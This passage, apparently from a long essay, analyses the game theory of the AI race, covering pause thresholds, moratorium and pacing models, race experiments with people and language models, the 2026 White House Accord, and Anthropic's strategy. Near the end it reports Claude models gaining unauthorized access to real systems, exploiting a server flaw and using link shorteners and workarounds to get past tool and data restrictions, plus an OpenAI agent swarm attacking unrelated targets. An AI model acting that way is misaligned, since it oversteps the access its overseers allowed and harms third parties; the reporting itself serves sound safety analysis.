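The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 percent only if D equals W, meaning that a catastrophe is only as bad as losing the race to a rival whose AI works as intended. If D is 99 times W, the crossover is 1 percent. Katja Grace had argued in TIME in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move.

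*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the same division with a different choice of actions. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline speed or an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to succeed. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. That increase is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the shared loss is below 2.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to develop at the baseline speed.

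### How confident a developer must be

Above the crossover, both developers building is still an equilibrium, so which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects of the other. The essay says that assurance is the hard part but does not calculate how much of it a developer needs. The calculation below extends the essay's game.

Let x be the probability that a developer gives to its rival pausing. Building instead of pausing improves its payoff by (1 − q)W in either case: if the rival pauses, it turns a draw into a likely win, and if the rival builds, it turns a likely loss into an even contest. Building adds to the danger only if the rival pauses, because otherwise the danger is there anyway. The expected cost of building is therefore x × qD. Pausing is the best response when that cost is at least as large as the gain:

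x ≥ (1 − q)W/(qD)

If D = 9W and q is 20 percent, x must be at least 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent. That minimum rises to 63 percent when q is 15 percent, 90 percent when q is 11 percent, and 100 percent at the crossover, where q is 10 percent. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets x at 50 percent, should pause only if q is above about 18 percent.

The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation is possible by the estimates of the people running the laboratories. But when D = 9W, 10 percent is exactly the crossover, where even a small doubt about the rival is enough to justify building. Sam Altman has called the probability "not zero" and Demis Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible", which are too vague to place either of them above or below the crossover.

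### What one developer's pause can do

Suppose a safety-focused developer, A, pauses, and its rival B sees the pause and believes it will last, so B's confidence x is now 100 percent. If q is above q*, pausing is B's best response, and the race stops. If q is below q*, B still builds, and A has hurt itself without making the world safer, as in the earlier table.

B's decision depends on its own estimate of q. If A puts the risk at 20 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, B will build regardless of what A does. By A's estimate, pausing alone then gives A −2.6 rather than −1.8. A cannot stop the race just by being more worried than B, but it might do so by pausing after showing B evidence that raises B's estimate from 5 to 15 percent.

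B's choice also depends on its values. If B thinks a catastrophe is only four times as bad as winning is good, its crossover is 20 percent, and it will build even if it agrees with A that the risk is 15 percent. Abraham and colleagues likewise make cooperation between the United States and China depend on a *shared* assessment that the risks exceed the benefits of being first.

When a developer races, its rival has less reason to expect it to pause. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to the case for racing partly because one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. In a stag hunt, all the harm from racing can come from this effect, because a developer that would have paused builds instead when it sees its rival building.

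### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues) keeps the probability of catastrophe fixed and varies the harm it would do. Two states choose between racing and a moratorium. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. The harm from a catastrophe is C. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes all.

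Unlike in the essay's game, a state that pauses can still win. The chances depend on the gap in capability and on luck, much as they do in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. With two equal states and little luck, a racing state beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time. The paper's formulas give these values of C above which pausing is the best response:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
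|---|---|---|
| Equal states, little luck, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same, with little luck, but a safe loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Unequal states: the leader | any cost | 1.4 |
| Unequal states: the laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the last two rows, luck is again low, the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88 percent of races in which both states made the same choice.

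In the first row, racing is the only equilibrium if C is below 1.6, both racing and pausing are equilibria if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pausing is the only equilibrium if C is above 8.9. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges as the hazard rises in their model. The essay's game has no range in which pausing is the only equilibrium, because pausing there does not reduce the danger from a rival that builds. In the moratorium model, pausing reduces that danger slightly, because the pausing state still wins 18 percent of the time and its wins are safe. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls from 15 percent to about 12. If C is high enough, that reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning from racing.

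A gap in capability can help or hurt the chances that both states pause. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too. If the states are equally capable, C must reach 8.9 before pausing is the only equilibrium.

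These thresholds generously assume that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and the extra time makes it certain to be safe. Such a moratorium is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. If the extra time removed only part of the 15 percent risk, pausing would be worth less and the thresholds would be higher.

States' behavior depends on how much harm they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue has been rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and new government safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but not of how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues accept that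 current investment suggests the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

### When the cost of ruin drops out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion: making the catastrophe worse does nothing to stop the race. In this model, two players watch the value of AGI, V, rise over time, and each can deploy at any moment by paying a cost I. If the winner takes everything and q is again the probability of catastrophe, the payoffs are:

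- leader: (1 − q)V − qD − I
- follower: −qD

A player deploys when leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the term −qD, so it cancels, leaving the condition V > I/(1 − q). The size of the catastrophe, D, therefore does not affect whether the player deploys.

D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile. The leader's payoff is positive only if V > (I + qD)/(1 − q). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Take I = 1, q = 20 percent and D = 9. The players deploy once V passes 1.25, but the leader's payoff is positive only above 3.5. At V = 2, the leader expects −1.2 and the follower −1.8, so each would rather lead than follow, but both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D were 90, the players would still deploy above 1.25, but the leader's payoff would be positive only above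 23.75.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race unless it also changed the payoffs. It could even speed up the race if each player thinks itself safer than its rival, a case Tan calls the Saviour's Trap.

The same cancellation happens in the essay's game. When the rival builds, the danger qD is part of both P and S, so building is better by (1 − q)W however large D is. D matters only if the rival might pause. Tan leaves that possibility out by treating following someone else as the only alternative to leading, so x in the confidence formula is zero. In Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, by contrast, a country that holds back from a first strike can expect peace, worth about 0, so the threshold for striking rises with D.

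Tan's result applies to a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy, so a high risk of catastrophe may still affect players that are unsure. Tan says that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a stag hunt, an agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

Tan also assumes that the system is equally dangerous whoever deploys it and that the follower gains no safety by waiting, although elsewhere in the model more research time makes AGI safer. Suppose the rival would deploy somewhat later, when q had fallen to 15 percent. With V = 2 and D = 9, leading is still better (−1.2 rather than −1.35). With D = 90, waiting is better (−13.5 rather than −17.4). Once waiting reduces the risk even slightly, D no longer cancels, and the players will wait if D is large enough. The moratorium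 model has the same property because a pausing state sometimes wins.

### Changing the assumptions

Unequal chances of winning change how sure each developer needs to be that its rival will pause, but not the crossover q*, which comes from the case where only one developer builds. If one developer would win 80 percent of races, then at q = 20 percent it needs to be 56 percent sure, while the weaker developer needs to be only 24 percent sure, because the leader gives up more by pausing.

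If q is below about 6 percent, the leader would rather have both build than both pause, so it has no reason to want an agreement. Game theorists call this ordering, T > P > R > S, a deadlock. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same ordering in each round. Over the whole race, safe play is better for both players only if the maximum private risk from unsafe play exceeds about 13 percent.

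Fear of losing has a similar effect. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a treaty would be unstable because falling months behind could mean never catching up. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, q* stays at 10 percent, but at q = 20 percent the confidence each developer needs rises from 44 to 62 percent. Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore a reason to want stronger assurance, but it doesn't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

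Assuming that only the winner's system matters may understate the value of pausing. If the loser finishes its system anyway, this second system could cause a catastrophe with probability r even when the first was safe. A developer that pauses removes this second danger. If both developers are equally likely to win and r is greater than W/D (11 percent when D = 9W), pausing is the best response even to a rival that builds. If q is also above 10 percent, a developer should pause whatever it expects its rival to do.

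Pausing probably also has downsides for a developer, which might include lost revenue or delayed medical advances. One commenter on the essay suggested that for some leaders they might include losing the chance to escape aging. If pausing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, half the value of winning, the crossover rises from 10 to 15 percent, and the confidence needed at q = 20 percent rises from 44 to 72 percent.

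A many-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model includes the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating earns a country an extra 0.1 each year, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year. The extra returns add up to 0.9 on average, so in the example above, the shared cost has to exceed 3.3 rather than 2.4 before going slowly is an equilibrium. A later expected arrival of AGI makes restraint harder if accelerating earns more in the meantime, but easier if going slowly earns more, perhaps because customers prefer reliable systems.

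A pause can reassure a rival only if the rival can check it. Above the crossover, inspections don't have to be perfect. At q = 20 percent, it would be enough for them to leave a developer 60 percent sure that its rival had paused, but at q = 11 percent it would not. Below the crossover, even perfect inspections fail in a game played only once, because each developer would still build after confirming that the other had paused. In repeated play, inspections could still help by letting each developer punish the other for speeding up.

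Tan adds that monitoring could backfire near the end of a race. If it shows that the rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader has time to be careful. But if the rival learns that the leader is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore suggests combining verification with an agreement to share the winnings. In the essay's game, halving both the winner's gain and the loser's loss lowers the crossover from 10 to about 5 percent. At q = 20 percent, each side then needs to be only 22 percent sure that the other will pause.

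## What one developer achieves by slowing down

A developer can slow down without stopping, and its system may be dangerous even if a rival finishes first. Gan's model includes both possibilities, so it can quantify what one developer achieves when it alone slows down.

Gan follows three laboratories through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan presents the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the real risk.

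### Shared hazard and a contest for a prize

Each laboratory picks the share x of its computing power that goes to capability research and keeps to it throughout, with safety research fixed at 5 percent. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the laboratory's computing power, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period as AI models help with the work. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed. Because K keeps growing, a slower laboratory also has more computing power by the time it reaches each level. Cutting x from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months.

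The monthly hazard from one laboratory is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. S is safety knowledge, which builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so knowledge gained early is very valuable.

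A laboratory's cumulative hazard is the sum of λ over the takeoff period. The industry's cumulative hazard, H, is the average of the three laboratories' cumulative hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The laboratories have two reasons to hurry. They prefer to earn money sooner, with a discount rate r of 0.25 percent a month, and they compete for a commercial prize. A laboratory that finishes at time Tₙ wins the prize with probability

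pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

where the sum runs over all the laboratories and κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a business worth B and the winner also gets a prize Π. Gan sets Π at three times B, so the prize is half of everything the three laboratories stand to gain. That fraction is π.

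How far the laboratories slow down depends on V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. In the baseline, V shrinks as research slows. A common rule delays all the laboratories together, so it leaves their chances of winning unchanged and costs them only r per month. The rule that maximizes their joint payoff slows them until

V = r

A laboratory choosing for itself counts only 1/N of the hazard its speed adds, where N is the number of laboratories, because the rest of the loss falls on its rivals. It also gains a better chance at the prize from each month it saves. It therefore stops slowing down much sooner, at

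V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three laboratories, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month, and the contest accounts for 7.5 points of that. Under the common rule, it is 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory therefore rejects any month of delay that would lower the cumulative hazard by less than 0.083, even though the three laboratories together would gain from a month that lowered it by only 0.0025.

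Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at 50 percent research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for them to race this fast, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

### When one of three laboratories slows down

Laboratories start at 50 percent research, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The best common rule would cut everyone's research to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. Gan then models what happens when only one laboratory adopts that limit, or a milder one, and its rivals choose their best responses. In the table, the third column is calculated from the hazard formula, and the other figures are Gan's.

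| Restrained laboratory's research | Rivals' research | Risk if rivals stayed at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three adopt the limit | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 66–67% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The 61 percent comes from converting the probabilities back into cumulative hazards. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.386 and a 6 percent probability to about 0.06. If one laboratory has the lower hazard and two have the higher one, the average is 0.944, and 1 − e^(−0.944) is 61 percent. The earlier split into 14 points of direct effect and 4 of response effect comes from this calculation. In the other two rows, the direct effect is an even larger part of the total.

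In the extended Armstrong model with two teams, the response effect was larger because only the winner's safety counted and the committed team seldom won. In Gan's model, each laboratory contributes a third of the hazard whether it wins or loses, so a laboratory that slows down removes most of its own third even if its rivals don't respond.

Removing that third of the hazard achieves only a fifth of what the common rule does, because the remaining hazard is so high that a catastrophe is likely anyway. Each further reduction helps more than the last, so one laboratory's restraint looks weak on its own but would be worth more if others also held back.

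A company also seems unlikely to keep to the 0.06 percent limit, because its takeoff period would last almost six years. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's payoff would roughly double. At 5 percent research, the laboratory would still have a 14 percent chance of winning and would lose only about 3 percent of its payoff, while the risk would fall by 10 points. A moderate slowdown therefore achieves more than half the risk reduction of a near halt, and the laboratory loses much less of its payoff. In the two-team Armstrong calculation, by contrast, the stronger promise was also the more profitable one.

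These figures depend on counting the slow laboratory's hazard in full even when its rivals finish years earlier. Gan assumes that a laboratory's danger ends when it completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can then help align later systems. If the first such AI could also make other laboratories' systems safe, a slow laboratory's hazard and its restraint would both matter less.

### When rivals speed up instead

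One laboratory's restraint changes its rivals' chances of winning, which can lead them to speed up or slow down. Suppose a rival's chance rises from 33 to 40 percent. Gaining an extra month now increases that chance slightly more than it would have before, because a head start matters most when a developer's chances are close to even. But the rival also expects to earn more if there is no catastrophe, so it has more to lose by raising the risk of one.

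For a small amount of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is lower. With two laboratories the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three the prize must be worth more than three times the business that every laboratory keeps, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a prize of exactly three times B, so a very small cut by one would leave the others' speed unchanged.

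Larger cuts have a different threshold. If one of three laboratories slows down so much that it has almost no chance of winning, the same formulas imply that the other two also slow down whenever the prize exceeds B. With five laboratories, the prize would have to exceed 11 times B for the other four to slow down. A safety-focused developer can therefore expect more help from its rivals when there are few of them and most of the profit goes to the winner. If there are many rivals and the losers also do well, they may speed up in response, which would offset part of the direct effect of its slowing down.

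A leader has some room to slow down without losing its place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. To fit that figure, about 81 percent of the follower's early progress has to come from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

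Slowing down at the wrong time can also backfire. In Gan's example, the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk slows the leader mostly late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The ceiling lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the probability that somebody does.

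### A pause backed by the threat of racing

The three laboratories in Gan's model each choose one speed and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival for breaking a promise. If all three had promised to follow the common rule, each would gain by speeding up again. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, and their conclusion is less bleak.

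In the model, safety is a threshold that rises at a steady rate g, whatever the firms do. A racing firm's capability rises at rate 1, which is faster than g. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the distance between that firm's capability and the threshold.

Only the leader's capability affects this hazard, so a follower that slows down has no direct effect on risk. Slowing down can even do harm, because the leader then has less reason to wait for the follower.

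Under the cooperative strategy, the follower races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, possibly zero, and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. When the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both wait for it to reach them. They then advance together at rate g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what racing adds to profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, and the price is the hazard. When the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold, there are three ranges:

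- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The upper limit depends only on α because a firm whose rival races regardless weighs the hazard against the growth in profit from its own capability. Above that limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

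In the middle range, a leader benefits from restraint only if its rival also holds back. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is equivalent to 0.9. The leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a small lead. If it paces and the follower also paces after catching up, neither firm is ever in danger. If the follower keeps racing, the leader gets a short safe period but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. A purely profit-seeking leader would refuse to pace, but a safety-focused one might accept a loss of only 1.5 percent for the chance that its rival would pace too.

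The threat of renewed racing can sustain such an arrangement. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever if either has gone faster. This works exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. The result assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because above that level a firm might not want to carry out the threat.

Pacing fails under several conditions:

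- **The firms see too little danger.** Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but if the hazard is below the lower limit, no threat makes permanent pacing worthwhile.
- **Safety is too far behind.** A leader well above the threshold would have to wait a long time, exposed to the hazard and giving up growth, so it may prefer to race on.
- **Each firm expects the other to race.** In the middle range this expectation confirms itself, as it does in a stag hunt.
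- **Progress stays hidden for too long.** If a firm's new models become visible only after a lag L, it can secretly build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, that is three months' worth of full-speed progress.

A single developer can do more about hidden progress than about the other conditions. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei promised on Anthropic's behalf to give evaluators access, which could serve this purpose if rivals learn what the evaluators see. Anthropic could then no longer race in secret, though its rivals still could until they gave the same access.

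### Do players respond to a rival's caution?

These models assume that rivals calculate their best responses. Two experiments tested how players actually respond, using the same simple race.

Two players each represent a company and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns more each round. If both companies are safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both are unsafe, each earns 2. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 units and its rival earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units but may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

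*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment that 340 of 471 recruits completed. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data supported neither of the predictions the researchers had made in advance: that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would influence their choices.

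The rival's last move mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so. For a player who would otherwise be unsafe 45 percent of the time, that would raise the probability to 66 percent. This fits the idea that caution encourages caution but does not establish it, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would also make the players' choices match. A planned analysis that gave each pair its own baseline found a much weaker link. Among players who had just been safe themselves, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. A similar analysis without the baselines put the figure at 1.9.

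When both players had been safe in the previous round, the one further ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, although this result was significant in only one version of the analysis. The pattern did not hold for leaders who had just been unsafe, so a developer that slows down and lets a reckless rival take the lead can't count on that rival to become safer.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. They compared 420 sequences of play, 60 from each model, with 340 from the people in the earlier experiment. To see what each group responded to, they trained a statistical model to predict that group's unsafe choices and measured how much the predictions relied on the rival's last move.

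| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer than people but gave its rival's last move about as much weight as they did. A rival's average level of caution is therefore a poor guide to whether it would respond to another developer's caution.

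Even a large weight on the rival's last move can be misleading. Claude Opus 5's weight was 43 percent, but it was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Each model played against a copy of itself, so both players behaved this way and the rival's last move mainly reflected the risk level. This setup also meant that no model faced a rival with a different policy, as a safety-focused developer's competitors would.

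It is also unclear how well the language models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail only for a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Instructions could outweigh the incentives. For the models tested this way, replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive with the most risk-tolerant one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

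In both experiments, players could lose their earnings through their own recklessness but not through a rival's. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, much of the reason to show restraint, or to reward a rival's, is that a disaster would hurt everyone. The experiments show how players react to competition, but they don't test whether a shared danger would make players more responsive to a rival's caution.

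### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia; reports from December name SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
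- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary. It has no penalties and no limits on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

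The companies have since set dates for some of these steps. Officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

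Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. It could still lower the risk if it led companies to do more safety work. If all three laboratories in the model raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. This reduction is slightly larger than the one a single laboratory achieves by almost halting its research. But the safer laboratories would also speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. A common rule on speed, with the same safety share, would lower the probability to about 4 percent.

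Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25 percent gain in productivity would lower the risk to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their original speed. They would speed up in response, however, which would raise the risk to 66 percent. A safety pledge in this model is therefore worth making, although competition reduces its benefit.

A pledge on speed would address the race itself, but in Gan's model every company would gain by breaking it. If only one company kept it, the result would be the 57 percent in the first row of the earlier table. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that such a pledge could survive if companies saw violations quickly and would respond by racing again. Outside auditors could reveal violations if they also tracked how fast each company was advancing and told its rivals. The Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a company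 that slowed down might be unable to tell whether the others had too.

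## What a careful developer achieves by joining the race

Only a developer that is already racing can slow down or admit auditors. Whether a safety-focused developer should join the race at all is a separate question. The usual case for joining has five premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
2. The careful developer has a real chance of finishing first, or at least of influencing whoever does.
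3. Its system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a rival's.
4. Its example or its research makes rivals safer.
5. Its presence does not speed up the race by enough to cancel these gains.

A careful developer can do good by winning the race with a safer system, even if nobody copies it. It can also do good without winning, by making other developers more careful. In both cases, the race must be one that would have happened anyway, and the developer must not speed it up too much.

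Anthropic is the best-known attempt to act on this argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it was founded on the idea that by building AI carefully, publishing its safety methods and arguing for sensible regulation, it could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. He thinks its record supports the strategy. No study measures how the race would have gone without Anthropic, so the evidence can only be assessed separately for each premise of the argument.

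### A race that would happen anyway

One company's absence would hardly stop powerful AI from arriving, because several well-funded companies are already racing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sums up the common form of this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". Anthropic's early history gives it some support. By its own account, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race accelerated without Claude.

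But every developer can make the same argument, and each one that joins the race because of it makes it stronger for the others. The argument was less obviously true in 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and fewer companies were trying to build such systems, and since then Anthropic has become one of the competitors that other developers are racing against.

The premise also leaves open when powerful AI will arrive. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which each developer has a safety range, the highest capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest it has reached. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its range. Suppose safety research needs four years to make some level of capability safe, but the race reaches that level in three. If the race would have taken four years with one fewer competitor,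 that competitor's participation made the outcome dangerous, even though the technology would have arrived either way.

Racing also makes some safety research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous prevents harm only if the developer is willing to hold the model back.

Someone who favors joining can accept all this and still argue that one developer barely changes the pace of the race. That is plausible for a small newcomer but less so for a leading company.

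### Keeping up without cutting corners

Anthropic has shown that a company with a reputation for caution can reach the front of the race. In September, even a critic wrote that it was winning (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to expect the opposite, since teams in its model gain speed by giving up safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so real developers who abandon safety may get there first. In the extended version of the Armstrong model, a team that commits to full safety wins only about 4 percent of its races against two rivals.

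The reply is that caution can also bring advantages. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. If so, the trade-off between safety and speed is less severe than these models assume. He adds that a company that isn't leading can still influence others, though less powerfully.

Anthropic's success is inconclusive because it has two possible explanations. Caution may slow a developer only slightly, or Anthropic may have kept up by being less cautious than it would have been without competitors. If the second is true, its success would support the premise that it can win but weaken the premise that its system would be safer.

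### How much safer its system is

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections for its more capable models, including classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says its safety policy pushed it to develop these protections.

Commercial incentives work against a developer's caution. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that AI laboratories are private companies with a reason to beat their competitors, whatever missions they declare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that Amodei himself ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Anthropic has also had public shareholders to satisfy since its stock market debut in November.

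Two of Anthropic's own reports bear on this premise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

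Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

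These reports show that even a developer that works hard on safety cannot reliably keep its models within limits. But they contain little evidence on the premise, which is about how Claude compares with rival models. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more problems than one that searches a few thousand, and a company that publishes its findings may look worse than one that does not.

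Amodei describes a more serious case at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His comparison would favor Anthropic slightly, but he heads Anthropic, which is OpenAI's competitor. A fair comparison would need outside evaluators to run the same tests and searches at every company.

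Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems. Cybersecurity researchers say people have already used Claude to commit fraud, try to create malware and, recently, steal Mexican government data. These cases are weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, unless a company's handling of present harms predicts how it will handle larger ones.

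### The Saviour's Trap

A developer that believes its own system is safer has an added reason to deploy early. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap and derives it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

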